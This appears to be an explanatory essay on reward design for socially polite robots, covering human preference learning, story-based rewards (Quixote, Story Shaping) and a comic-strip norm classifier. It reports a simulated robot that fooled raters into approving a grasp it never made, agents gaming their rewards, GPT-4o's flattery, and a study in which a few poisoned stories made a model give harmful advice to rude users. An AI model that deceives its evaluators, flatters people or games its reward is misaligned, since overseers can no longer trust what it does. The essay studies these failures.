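Suppose a robot lets someone with a pram through a door first in clip A, and goes first itself in clip B. If the model gives A a total reward of 2 and B a total reward of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

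The prediction depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards. If the model added 1 point to every step in both clips, the prediction would still be 73%, because the clips are equally long. But a robot that earns an extra point for every step has a reason never to finish. The comparisons don't determine this constant, so Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards to an average of zero. That convention is sensible, but it isn't based on how much people mind waiting.

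Christiano and colleagues also note that the learned reward tends to be positive for behaviour that usually leads to success. This can speed up learning, and on some simulated robot tasks the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Such a reward also resembles the praise for intermediate steps that trapped the dogs. Their closest result to a positive circuit came from the video game Pong, when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

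Short clips have another drawback for a robot moving through a crowd. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers only a metre or two per clip, so a rater might see it glide through a gap and miss that somebody had stopped three seconds earlier to make room. Longer clips would help, and Christiano and colleagues found them more useful per clip, but they take more of the rater's time.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

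More feedback doesn't help if the person giving it can't see what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. It appeared to be holding the object, so the evaluators approved. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

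The reward model correctly predicted that people would like the clip, but those people had misjudged what the robot was doing. Asking them more questions about the same camera view would have reinforced the error. A robot trained to be polite could be wrongly rewarded in a similar way. For example, it might appear to wait patiently in a clip filmed from the front while blocking a wheelchair behind it. No experiment described here has produced that result, but the training would reward the robot as if it had behaved politely.

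Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, removed human error by having a computer answer the comparisons using the true reward. It answered more than 52,000 per task, and the reward models predicted its answers to new comparisons very well. In two of the three simulated tasks, a robot helped a person with feeding or with scratching an itch. In the third, a simple arm reached for a target.

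| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all of the training examples for feeding, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the model could reward moving the spoon further back rather than closer to the mouth. If a spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth is at +5 and one at the mouth is at 0, then one behind the head might be at −15 and would get an even higher reward. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. It scored 277 on the learned reward, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward.

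This is the same problem as in the hospital corridor example from the first section, but here it was measured. The problem didn't show up in the 97.6% accuracy because that was measured on behaviour like that in the examples, and training moved the robot away from such behaviour. Tien and colleagues recommend using more varied examples and asking for further comparisons during training.

### Artificial judges and agreeable machines

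Human raters are slow, so some developers hand the judging to a *vision-language model*, a program that takes images and text and answers in text. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses the model's verdict as a potential, so a mistaken verdict doesn't change which policy is best. If the verdict is the reward itself, the robot can gain reward by exploiting the model's errors. A model given the same single camera view as a person could mistake the same false grasp for a real one. Affection for a robot's big eyes is less likely to sway the model, but it may have biases that people don't share, and a robot that trains against it for millions of steps has many chances to find them.

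Language models offer some evidence that rewarding a system for people's approval can make it serve their interests less well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the rewards that limited flattery.

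GPT-4o and a robot rewarded for smiles are both judged by the people they serve, before those people know whether the help was any good. But a chatbot can flatter in many more ways than Pepper, which had only four actions, and it collects ratings from millions of people, while Pepper had a few thousand encounters at most. A robot's work is also easier to check, because people can see, for example, whether a parcel arrived. The GPT-4o case therefore makes it more plausible that robots would learn to exploit a reward for smiles, but it doesn't show how often they would. The risk is most direct for robots that use a language model to talk, since they may inherit its tendency to flatter.

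## Rewards built from the plots of stories

Quixote, which Harrison and Riedl presented in 2016, turns a collection of stories about how a task should go into a reward function. People can write these stories in advance without seeing the robot, whereas people who rate a robot can judge only what it has already done. Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote on a simulated bank robbery rather than an example of good conduct because they were designing characters for video games, where a believable robber is useful.

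### From sixty stories to a reward

The stories came from earlier research on automatic storytelling. For *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2013) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to describe how a bank robbery would go. The workers wrote 60 stories about John the robber and Sally the teller, in sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. In one, John shows Sally a gun, takes the money and leaves. Sally then calls the police, who catch him, and he is convicted.

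Quixote processes the stories in five stages:

1. It groups sentences with similar meanings into *plot events*, such as John showing his gun, and discards sentences that fit no group.
2. It works out from the stories which events come before which others, and which never occur in the same story. This produced about 350,000 permitted plots, most of which differ only in the order of events.
3. It compares each event with the actions available in the simulation, and deletes events that match none of them.
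4. It arranges the remaining plots in a *trajectory tree*. Each path from the root to a tip is one complete plot, and two plots share a branch until they diverge.
5. It gives points for actions that move the agent along a branch.

The third stage relies on *word vectors*, lists of numbers chosen so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Quixote adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, does the same for the label of an action, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two sums. The cosine is 1 if the sums point in the same direction and lower if they diverge. If an event E contains n sentences, e₁ to eₙ, its similarity to an action A is the average:

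sim(E, A) = [cos(e₁, A) + cos(e₂, A) + … + cos(eₙ, A)] / n

An action matches an event if this average is above a threshold the designer chooses. During training, an action that completes the next event in a permitted plot earns 2 × sim(E, A) points, so a similarity of 0.7 earns 1.4 points. Every other action loses 1 point.

These points measure how closely the wording of an action resembles the wording of an event, which has little to do with how much the event matters. In Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl had weighted each event by the share of plots that contained it, on the grounds that storytellers include what is essential. That weighting is a better measure of importance, but it would undervalue courtesies, because few stories about a pharmacy would mention the customer saying thank you, while nearly every one has the customer going there.

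The penalty of 1 point for other actions also discourages the robot from pursuing distant events. With γ at 0.9, as in the robbery, an event that earns 1.4 points is worth pursuing for its own sake if it takes one unrewarded action to reach (−1 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 0.26), but not if it takes two (−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 1.4 ≈ −0.77). A robot that had to cross a shop to join the queue would need a bigger reward. Harrison and Riedl chose 2 and −1, like the points in Pharmacy World, because they worked.

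### Keeping track of the plot

Many actions in stories can be repeated, such as entering a building. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state records only a character's location, and entering a bank earns points, the character earns them every time they enter.

If entering the bank earns 1.6 points and leaving loses 1, then with γ at 0.9 each trip in and out gains 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7 points, and repeating it for ever earns a discounted total of about 3.7. The greeting robot got stuck in the same kind of loop.

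Quixote prevents this loop by making the agent's place in the trajectory tree part of the state. Once John has entered the bank, the agent moves to the next point in the tree, where entering again completes nothing and loses 1 point. Going in and out forever now earns 1.6 points once and loses 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of −7.4.

This also lets the reward depend on what happened much earlier. In Pharmacy World, the right move on leaving the bank depended on whether the agent had already obtained a prescription, and its place in the tree showed whether it had. But the agent has to learn what to do at each point in the tree separately, so the problem grows in proportion to the tree's size. Harrison and Riedl considered this acceptable because the agent has to be trained only once for each environment.

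Quixote gives points for progress and never subtracts them later, so unlike potential-based shaping, it can change which policy is best. In *STO-RL* (2026), a language model writes an ordered list of subgoals, and progress through the list becomes a potential. With that method, a list of polite subgoals would not stop a robot from robbing the pharmacy if robbery was already the best policy.

### The robbery, with and without stories

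Robbery World contains John, Sally, the police and a few objects, including a gun, a note, a bag and a cash register. A single policy chooses from 97 possible actions for all three parties, so the agent controls the whole scene rather than only the robber. A run ends when John leaves with the money, dies or is arrested.

Harrison and Riedl trained the agent for 500,000 runs under each of six rewards. They called a policy *consistent* if its best sequence of actions matched one of the plots used in training.

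| Reward | Plots in the tree | What happens | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for any ending | no tree | The police arrive at once and arrest John before he takes anything | No |
| Points if John leaves with the money | no tree | John walks in, opens the register, takes the money and leaves | No |
| Stories, with actions matched by hand | not given | A full robbery, including the police | Yes |
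| Stories, threshold 0.8 | 3 | A robbery without the police | Yes |
| Stories, threshold 0.7 | 52 | Much the same as with matching by hand | Yes |
| Stories, threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | John keeps showing Sally the gun | Yes |

With the stories, the agent acted out something recognisable as a bank robbery, whereas without them it took the shortest route to its reward, as the pharmacy robot would.

The result at 0.7 also shows that reinforcement learning can get an agent past gaps in a script, where an agent that could only follow the text would get stuck. At that threshold, Quixote found no match for Sally taking the money out of the register or for the police arriving, so neither action earned points. The agent performed both anyway, presumably because they made later, rewarded events possible.

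The only two policies in which nobody threatens Sally are the two that failed the consistency test. In one of them the bank also keeps its money, although the police arrest a man who has not yet done anything. The longer, more menacing version suits a video game, but it teaches worse conduct than the agent showed before its rewards were built from stories.

### When the words match but the acts do not

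With a lower threshold, more events survive the matching stage, so the number of plots rises from 3 to 2,936 and the tree grows from 11 points to 6,047. Many of the additional matches are false. For example, no action in Robbery World corresponds to the plot event "John sees Sally". At a threshold of 0.6, Quixote matched events like this one to John showing Sally the gun, probably because the sentences share two names and a similar verb.

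The loop guard tracks events rather than actions, so it can't stop the agent from repeating an action that matches several events in a row. The agent can complete a new event with each repetition, and each showing of the gun earns at least 1.2 points (2 × 0.6). This repetition is specification gaming, and Harrison and Riedl acknowledged that most people would find it unnatural, even though it was technically consistent with the stories.

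At 0.8, by contrast, Quixote found no match between the police's actions and the events involving them, so it deleted those events and the crime had no consequences.

A threshold between the two worked in Robbery World, but no threshold can make the method sensitive to word order, because adding up word vectors gives the same total in any order. "The robot lets the customer go first" and "the customer lets the robot go first" therefore have the same vector. Harrison and Riedl reported no mistake of this kind, but manners often depend on who does what for whom.

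Newer systems with better language software have had similar problems. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied vision-language models that compare a video of an agent with a written instruction and reward the agent according to how well the two match. The models gave high scores to agents that did only half of the task or did the two halves in the wrong order. They also gave high scores when the researchers added "do not" to an instruction to reverse its meaning. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents trained with these rewards did worse than agents that had no extra reward.

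Huang and colleagues also found that false rewards harmed learning more than missing ones. They took a reward that recognised subgoals perfectly, then either deleted some of its rewards or added small ones in the wrong places. Their remedy gives a single reward when the similarity passes a strict threshold, and reduces rewards that occur unusually often. It raised average scores by 67% for one kind of reward model and 22% for the other, though both did worse in one of the three games.

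This suggests setting Quixote's threshold high, but the argument is weaker for manners. In those games, the agent still earned a point for reaching the final goal, so a missing reward along the way only made the goal harder to find. A robot's other rewards are unlikely to make up for a missing reward for courtesy. If "wait behind the other customers" matches no action, for example, the robot gets no reward for waiting.

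### Whose conduct the stories reward

Harrison and Riedl's measure of success misses the same errors as the reward does. It compares the agent's behaviour with the plots used in training, which are those that remain after the matching stage. At 0.8, the agent was compared with three plots that no longer included the police, so it couldn't be marked down for leaving them out.

Quixote's reward formula does not distinguish protagonists from antagonists, although Georgia Tech described the system as learning that it earns rewards for acting like the protagonist of a story. In Robbery World, any character earns points by advancing the plot, whether John is showing the gun or Sally is pressing the alarm. Quixote also awards points when the police arrest John, because it counts the arrest as another plot event and not as a bad outcome. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and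 Wrong* (2016), Riedl said that an agent should in theory be able to learn from the fates of villains that some behaviour leads to bad outcomes.

Riedl was more cautious about what Quixote had learned. According to a comment quoted in GreaterWrong's link post *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. This description is accurate because a large enough reward for theft would outweigh the points for following the plot.

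Neither the Pharmacy World experiment nor the robbery experiment tested whether stories that ordinary people write about an ordinary errand would make an agent polite. For Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl drew the graph of permitted plots themselves, and it contained no theft. They also matched its events to the simulation by hand. The robbery experiment used stories from the public, but these described a crime.

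Riedl told Science Friday that even when people tell a very simple story, they tend to describe what *should* happen, so their characters stand in line and don't steal. Riedl's long-term aim was to give the system the stories of a whole culture. When asked about violence on television, Riedl replied that machine learning picks out the most common patterns, and that stories about antiheroes are a small minority.

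Recent experiments with language models cast doubt on that reassurance. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The paper then tested the model as an ordinary chat assistant, on topics that none of the stories covered. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

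A pattern in fewer than 2% of the stories was enough to change the model's behaviour when the situation called for it. Manners also matter most in rare situations, so a robot that stops being polite when someone shouts at it has learned the wrong behaviour. The comparison with Quixote is loose because the language model learned to write the stories rather than to earn rewards for following them. Quixote discards sentences that fit no group, which should remove some rare behaviour. But if a behaviour is common enough to form an event, Quixote will reward it on the branches where it occurs.

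The model was also more likely to pick up habits from characters who resembled it, for example from helpful characters rather than dismissive ones. The effect of bad behaviour in a story may therefore depend as much on which character does it as on how often it happens.

### One story and a list of facts

Collecting dozens of stories for each task is a lot of work. *Story Shaping*, by Peng, Cui and colleagues including Riedl (2023), reduced the number to one. Its agents play text games, in which the computer describes a place in words and the player types short commands. The work involves no robot or moving simulation.

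The method converts the story into a *knowledge graph*, a set of facts in the form ⟨subject, relation, object⟩. These facts are called triples. "I drink coffee in the kitchen", for instance, gives ⟨you, DRINK, coffee⟩ and ⟨you, in, kitchen⟩. As the agent plays, it builds a second graph of the game world by answering questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" from the text on the screen. Whenever new triples appear in the second graph, the software counts how many of them are also in the story's graph. If there are n, the agent receives

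reward = game score + α × ρ × n + β × (bonus for exploring)

where α, β and ρ are numbers that set the size of the extra rewards. The bonus for exploring depends on how much the agent has learned about the game world.

An agent that drinks a second cup of coffee adds no new triple, so it earns no further reward. This prevents reward loops more simply than Quixote does, and in one respect better, because showing somebody a gun five times would earn points only once. But a robot would also earn nothing for thanking a second person if the story contains a single ⟨you, THANK, customer⟩.

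The graph deliberately leaves out the order of events. Peng and colleagues expected the agent to learn by trial and error which events must come first. That works when the game enforces the order, for example if customers can't get clothes from the shop until they have paid. But manners mostly concern sequences that nothing enforces. A visitor can knock after opening the door, and a robot can go to the counter before joining the queue. Both would produce the same triples as the same actions in the proper order.

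The graph also records what a character does, so it has no obvious way to represent what a character refrains from doing. An agent rewarded for following a story about a patient customer would earn points for being in the shop and for paying, but probably none for refraining from pushing past people.

Other researchers have made order central. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) rewards a robot for going through the stages of a video demonstration in sequence. At each moment, the software estimates the probability Pⱼ that the robot is at stage j. It also keeps a running score, Cⱼ, for how well the robot has covered all the stages up to j in order:

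Cⱼ now = the larger of (Cⱼ one step earlier) and (Cⱼ₋₁ now × Pⱼ now)

The reward is the score for the next-to-last stage multiplied by the probability that the robot is at the last stage. Earlier scores are calculated the same way, so a robot can't make up for a missing stage by doing the others well. Suppose the stages are joining the queue, paying and leaving with the medicine. If the probability for each stage is 0.9, the robot earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If it skips the queue and the first probability falls to 0.05, it earns about 0.04.

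*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) uses the same measure to decide which of two clips of a robot is better, so that no person has to compare them. This removes the errors of human raters, but it scores every clip against a single demonstration video, which permits only one order of events, whereas Quixote's tree allows thousands of acceptable plots. A polite robot sometimes has to depart from that order, for instance to let somebody with a crying child go first.

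### Breakfast, a coupon and a visit to the doctor

Peng and colleagues tested Story Shaping on three games about everyday life. In *9:05*, the player wakes up and has to get to work. The other two games are about buying clothes and getting medicine for a cold. The researchers trained one agent with a short story about the task and another without it, then ran each 20 times. For the last column of the table, people read one transcript from each agent and chose the one that showed more common sense, including knowledge of social norms.

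| Game | Average steps (story / no story) | "Commonsense score" (story / no story / maximum) | Readers' choice (story / no story / equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to work | 16.30 / 7.25 | 3.90 / 0.40 / 4 | 64% / 9% / 27% |
| Buying clothes | 12.35 / 6.30 | 3.70 / 0.90 / 4 | 67% / 8% / 25% |
| Seeing a doctor | 19.15 / 14.30 | 6.70 / 0.70 / 8 | 54% / 23% / 23% |

Both agents won every run of the first two games and 95% of runs of the third, so the story rewards lengthened the agent's route without making it win less often. These extra rewards had to be fairly large. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Peng and colleagues used, winning *9:05* after 16 steps rather than 7 reduces the value of the 5 points for winning from about 2.3 to 0.9, and the rewards for the breakfast and the shower in the story had to make up the difference.

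Peng and colleagues define the commonsense score as the total extra reward the agent collects during a test, so the score is not independent evidence of common sense. Their appendix lists the rewards in *9:05* as 2 points for taking a shower and 2 for eating a Pop-Tart. The story that trained the agent mentions a Pop-Tart breakfast followed by a shower. The score therefore shows that the agent learned to collect its reward, but a reward unrelated to common sense could have produced an equally high score.

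Readers preferred the agent with the story in all three games, and the difference was statistically significant in the first two. But Peng and colleagues recruited only 30 people, and the percentages match 7 readers out of 11, 8 out of 12 and 7 out of 13. Readers were more evenly divided on which transcript made it easier to understand why the agent acted as it did. Some preferred the agent without a story because its shorter games were easier to follow.

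These games may also have little to do with manners. Showering before work may benefit colleagues, but using a coupon, trying on clothes and drinking hot water affect nobody else. Seeing a doctor to get a prescription is closer to a matter of manners. The readers judged common sense and social norms in a single question, so an agent could have done well by following a sensible routine without showing consideration for others.

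Peng and colleagues also replaced the human-written stories with ones by ChatGPT, which had little information about the games. Its stories included things that were not in the games, such as a cup of coffee and a directory of shops. Readers still preferred the agent with the story, by 71% to 14% in *9:05* and by 63% to 25% in the shopping game, and the agents finished every test game. The method tolerates such mistakes well because triples that can't occur in the game add no reward.

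### Recognisable thieves and thugs

Peng and colleagues then used the same method to give agents different characters. The new game was set in a fantasy town, where the player could collect valuables before finishing in a meadow. They wrote a story for each of four characters: an adventurer, a thief, a thug and a "bum" who wants to do as little as possible. The thief takes gold bars from a manor and a sack of gold from a hall. The thug finds and kills a watchmaker who once cheated him.

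Twenty-nine people read pairs of transcripts and chose which agent was a given character, such as the thief, or answered that they couldn't tell. In each pair, one agent had been trained on that character's story and the other on a different character's.

| Character | Correct | Incorrect | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Adventurer | 63% | 16% | 22% |
| Thug | 73% | 12% | 15% |
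| Bum | 65% | 24% | 12% |

The thug was the easiest agent to recognise. Its "commonsense score" consisted of 5 points for hitting the watchmaker. Peng and colleagues wanted it to act like a thug and it did, so its behaviour was neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralisation. All four agents reached the meadow in every test, so the usual measure of success would not have distinguished the murderer from the adventurer.

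The source of the stories partly limited their content. When Peng and colleagues asked ChatGPT for stories about the same characters, its restrictions on violence prevented it from writing one for the thug, but it wrote one for the thief, with directions to the gold in the hall and the manor.

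## Rewards from a classifier trained on a children's comic strip

Quixote and Story Shaping reward an agent for doing what the characters in a story do, so an agent trained on a story about a thug learns to act like one. *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, makes it clear whom to copy. It shows two boys in everyday situations, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), Al Nahian, Frazier, Harrison and Riedl used the strip to train a *normative classifier*, a program that reads a description of an action and labels it as conforming to social norms or breaking them. Harrison and Riedl had previously built Quixote.

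### From 1,387 sentences to a classifier

The researchers collected text from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older ones because ideas of good behaviour had changed since the 1940s. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that the classifier couldn't rely on them. They labelled every sentence about Gallant as normative (acceptable) and every sentence about Goofus as non-normative, which gave them 1,387 labelled sentences without anyone having to judge each one. They used half for training and half for testing.

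The best classifier started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. BERT labelled 61.4% of the test sentences correctly before any training on the strip, not much better than chance, and 90.8% afterwards. XLNet, a similar model, reached 84.6%. Twenty people who labelled sentences from the strip agreed with the strip's own labels 81.8% of the time.

The classifier's 90.8% measures how well it tells the strip's two boys apart, and doesn't make it a better judge of manners than people. It had been trained on hundreds of examples of what this strip treats as acceptable. The people also answered a slightly different question, because their instructions asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. Most of their disagreements with the strip were over Gallant's actions, only 76.8% of which they recognised as acceptable. When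 they did call an action acceptable, they matched the strip 92.5% of the time.

### How well the lesson travels

A robot will meet few situations from the strip, so the classifier's performance on other material matters more. Al Nahian and colleagues tested it on two collections of story events. One came from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, from which they removed the racist and misogynistic entries. The other came from fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Doctor Who*.

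Five people labelled each event. The researchers kept a *Plotto* event if at most one person disagreed with the rest, and a science fiction event only if all five agreed. This left 555 of 900 events from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 from science fiction. The tests therefore leave out most of the disputed cases, which a robot among people can't avoid.

The table gives accuracy on the new material with no training on it (*zero-shot*) and after some extra training. The second column, calculated from the published precision and recall figures, gives the accuracy of a program that always answers with the more common label.

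| Material | Always the same answer | BERT / XLNet, trained on the strip only | BERT / XLNet, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strip itself | about 51% | 90.8% / 84.6% | – |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% / 54.3% | 83.8% / 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 65.0% / 73.1% | 87.4% / 83.9% |

On *Plotto*, the best zero-shot result is no better than always giving the same answer, so the 74% figure does not show that the classifier can usually be trusted with new stories. Its answers do correlate with the human labels (0.34, where guessing would give about zero), so some of what it learned carries over.

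The higher figures in circulation come from *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, published in 2021 by the same four researchers, which reports that the classifier scored 83% and 85% on zero-shot tests. These zero-shot results don't appear in the earlier study's published tables or in those of its preprint, *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019). The 83% matches the accuracy on *Plotto* after extra training. No accuracy on either collection is 85%, though BERT recognised 85% of the acceptable science fiction events after extra training. The 2021 paper seems to have quoted results from the further-trained classifiers as if they were zero-shot.

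The 2021 experiments used the classifier with no extra training, so the relevant accuracy is about 65% to 74%, if the new situations are roughly as unfamiliar as *Plotto* and *Star Trek*.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, also tried the strip-trained classifier on ROCstories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events like going for a jog or taking a test. It didn't transfer well, so they collected new labels and trained another classifier from scratch. This is discouraging for using such a classifier in robots, since jogging and school tests are closer to the strip's subject matter than spaceships are. The classifier may have transferred poorly because most sentences about ordinary life describe neither good nor bad manners, while the strip contains only clear examples of each.

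The same researchers used such classifiers to penalise GPT-2, an early language model, for writing about bad behaviour. This worked, though in one case less well than the classifier's count suggested. For the science fiction collection, the share of sentences classified as non-normative fell from 35.1% to 15.8%, a drop of 55%. Human raters put the share at 26.6% before and 18.3% after, a drop of 31%. For the other two collections, the drop measured by the classifier was close to the drop measured by the raters.

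### Three ways to feed the verdict to an agent

Al Nahian, Frazier, Harrison and Riedl wanted an agent that does its task and also behaves well. Their agents play text games. At each step the agent gets a list of possible commands, and a neural network gives each one a *preference score*. The agent picks a command at random, but commands with higher scores are more likely to be picked. A second network estimates how much reward will follow, which helps the first one learn.

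The classifier reads a sentence describing the chosen action and produces two numbers, L_norm for how strongly it considers the action normative and L_non for the opposite. Either number can be positive or negative. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* compares three ways of using them:

- **GG-pos**: reward = task reward × L_norm
- **GG-mix**: reward = task reward × (L_norm − L_non)
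- **GG-shaped**: new preference score = old preference score × (L_norm − L_non)

The first two methods change the reward. GG-shaped uses *policy shaping*, which re-ranks the agent's candidate actions without changing the reward. Earlier researchers had used policy shaping to incorporate advice from people. Here the classifier replaces the human adviser and classifies every available command at every step. A fourth method added the classifier's output to the training loss, but those agents generally had trouble learning a stable policy.

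All three formulas use multiplication, which has odd consequences. In an invented example, a polite action gets L_norm = 2 and L_non = 0, a difference of 2, and a rude action gets L_norm = 0.5 and L_non = 2.5, a difference of −2.

| Method and starting number | Polite action | Rude action |
|---|---|---|
| GG-pos, task reward 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| GG-mix, task reward 1 | 2 | −2 |
| GG-pos or GG-mix, task reward 0 | 0 | 0 |
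| GG-pos, task reward −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| GG-mix, task reward −1 | −2 | 2 |
| GG-shaped, preference score 1 | 2 | −2 |
| GG-shaped, preference score −1 | −2 | 2 |

GG-pos and GG-mix work as intended when the task reward is positive. When it is zero, politeness has no effect on the reward under either method. When it is negative, both methods give the rude action a higher reward than the polite one, and GG-mix makes the rude action's reward positive.

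GG-shaped has a similar weakness that is harder to spot. Before shaping, an agent that gives two commands a preference score of 1 each picks either with equal probability, and so does an agent that gives both a score of −1, because only the difference between the scores matters. After re-ranking, the first agent picks the polite command 98% of the time, while the second picks the rude one 98% of the time. Adding the verdict to the preference score would avoid this, since −1 + 2 is still more than −1 − 2.

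Zero task rewards are very common in the researchers' own test worlds, because the agent earns points only for completing parts of its task. Negative task rewards seem to be absent. The researchers describe no deduction for failing a game, and the clerk in one of the worlds loses the chance of a reward by helping people but doesn't go below zero. Nothing in GG-shaped's design keeps preference scores positive, and the researchers don't report how often they were negative. Training may partly compensate, since the network learns from what happens after the re-ranking.

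The result would be worse for a robot in a corridor. JESSI's navigation reward deducts 0.5 points for touching a person. If a classifier gave "he shoved past her" a difference of −2, GG-mix would turn that deduction into a 1-point bonus.

### The playground, the bank and the post office

The three worlds present different conflicts between manners and the task. In each, the researchers trained every kind of agent five times and compared it with an agent that received only the task reward.

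**Playground World** has the mildest conflict. The agent is a member of a sports team who has to collect and put on gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. Along the way it can help team-mates, interrupt them or make fun of them, none of which is part of the task. All the agents learned to earn the full task reward. GG-pos and GG-shaped chose normative actions about 40% of the time, while the ordinary agent learned that these actions were unnecessary.

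This is puzzling for GG-pos, because under the printed formula it gets zero reward for helping a team-mate, the same as the ordinary agent. At one point the researchers describe the normative reward as *added* to the agent's training signal, so perhaps the program differed from the formula. Alternatively, the rescaled rewards may have left GG-pos with less settled behaviour.

The 40% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers defined normative actions broadly. They labelled the actions needed for the shortest route through the task as task-oriented and counted every other available action as normative unless it made the main task fail. Taken literally, this definition counts making fun of a team-mate as normative, just like helping one.

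In **Superhero World**, the agent must find out about a bank robbery and then stop it. It can beat the informant and shoot the robber, or it can do the informant a favour, ask about the robbery and persuade the robber to surrender. The violent route is shorter, just as robbery was the shorter route in the pharmacy errand. For this world, the researchers compared normative actions directly with non-normative ones, which is a better measure.

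The ordinary agent favoured violence, while GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful route almost every time. All the agents completed the task. This is the strongest evidence for the two formulas that multiply the task reward by the classifier's output, and the formulas help to explain it. The agent earns its task reward by finding something out or stopping the robbery, and it can do either violently or peacefully, so the classifier's output multiplies a reward that isn't zero.

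The multiplier still has to be large enough for GG-pos to favour the peaceful action. If the peaceful route takes five more steps and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the peaceful action's L_norm has to be about 1.7 times the violent one's. With γ at 0.99, about 1.05 times is enough. The researchers also warn that with the wrong weighting, the agent may still learn the violent policy.

GG-shaped did worse here, taking peaceful actions more than half the time but not consistently. Each action had three descriptions, and the game picked one at random at every step. The classifier mislabelled some descriptions, so the same action could move up the ranking at one step and down at the next.

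In **Clerk World**, a post office clerk has to find and stamp forms, ten of which lie around the building. The clerk can also help or question a coworker or customer, but each time, a random form becomes worthless. The researchers meant this to represent the time a helpful clerk loses.

The ordinary agent, GG-pos and GG-mix all learned not to help. The researchers suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. Their formulas multiply the verdict by the task reward, which is zero for helping, so the normative reward could never have been big enough. Only GG-shaped kept helping, and it earned about 40% of the highest task score observed. According to the researchers, it was two to six times more normative than the alternatives throughout training.

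Some of the missing 60% may be due to how the classifier scored walking, rather than to kinder behaviour. For all four compass directions, from "go north" to "go west", its average score for "non-normative" was higher than its score for "normative". GG-shaped may therefore have avoided walking and found fewer forms as a result. The researchers note that the fall in task reward late in training didn't come from an increase in normative actions.

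Because the classifier scores each sentence separately, it also rates a clerk's tenth offer of help as highly as the first, even if the customer no longer needs help. Quixote's loop guard handled this kind of repetition, but GG-shaped has no equivalent.

Later researchers have kept re-ranking but modified it. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) combines the agent's policy with several classifiers in adjustable proportions, and *Patronus* splits the moral verdict into five dimensions.

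### Judging the sentence instead of the act

The classifier receives only a sentence describing each action. The researchers worried that their own sentences would be biased, so they asked 50 workers on Mechanical Turk to describe how someone in the agent's role would carry out each action. In the sample question, a shopper stands in a grocery aisle next to a bin of carrots, and the action is "Eat carrot". The sample answer, "He ate the carrot but it was gross", leaves out whether he paid for it.

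The researchers published the classifier's average scores for 36 actions. A selection shows how loosely they follow conduct:

| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 | +0.155 |
| Avoid meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | +0.148 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | +0.122 |
| Join meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | +0.090 |
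| Give money | 0.325 | 0.244 | +0.081 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

The classifier rates only five of the 36 actions as leaning towards non-normative: beating the informant and walking in any of the four compass directions. It rates walking south worst. It rates taking money above giving it, and skipping the team meeting above joining it. It also rates making fun of people and shooting robbers as acceptable.

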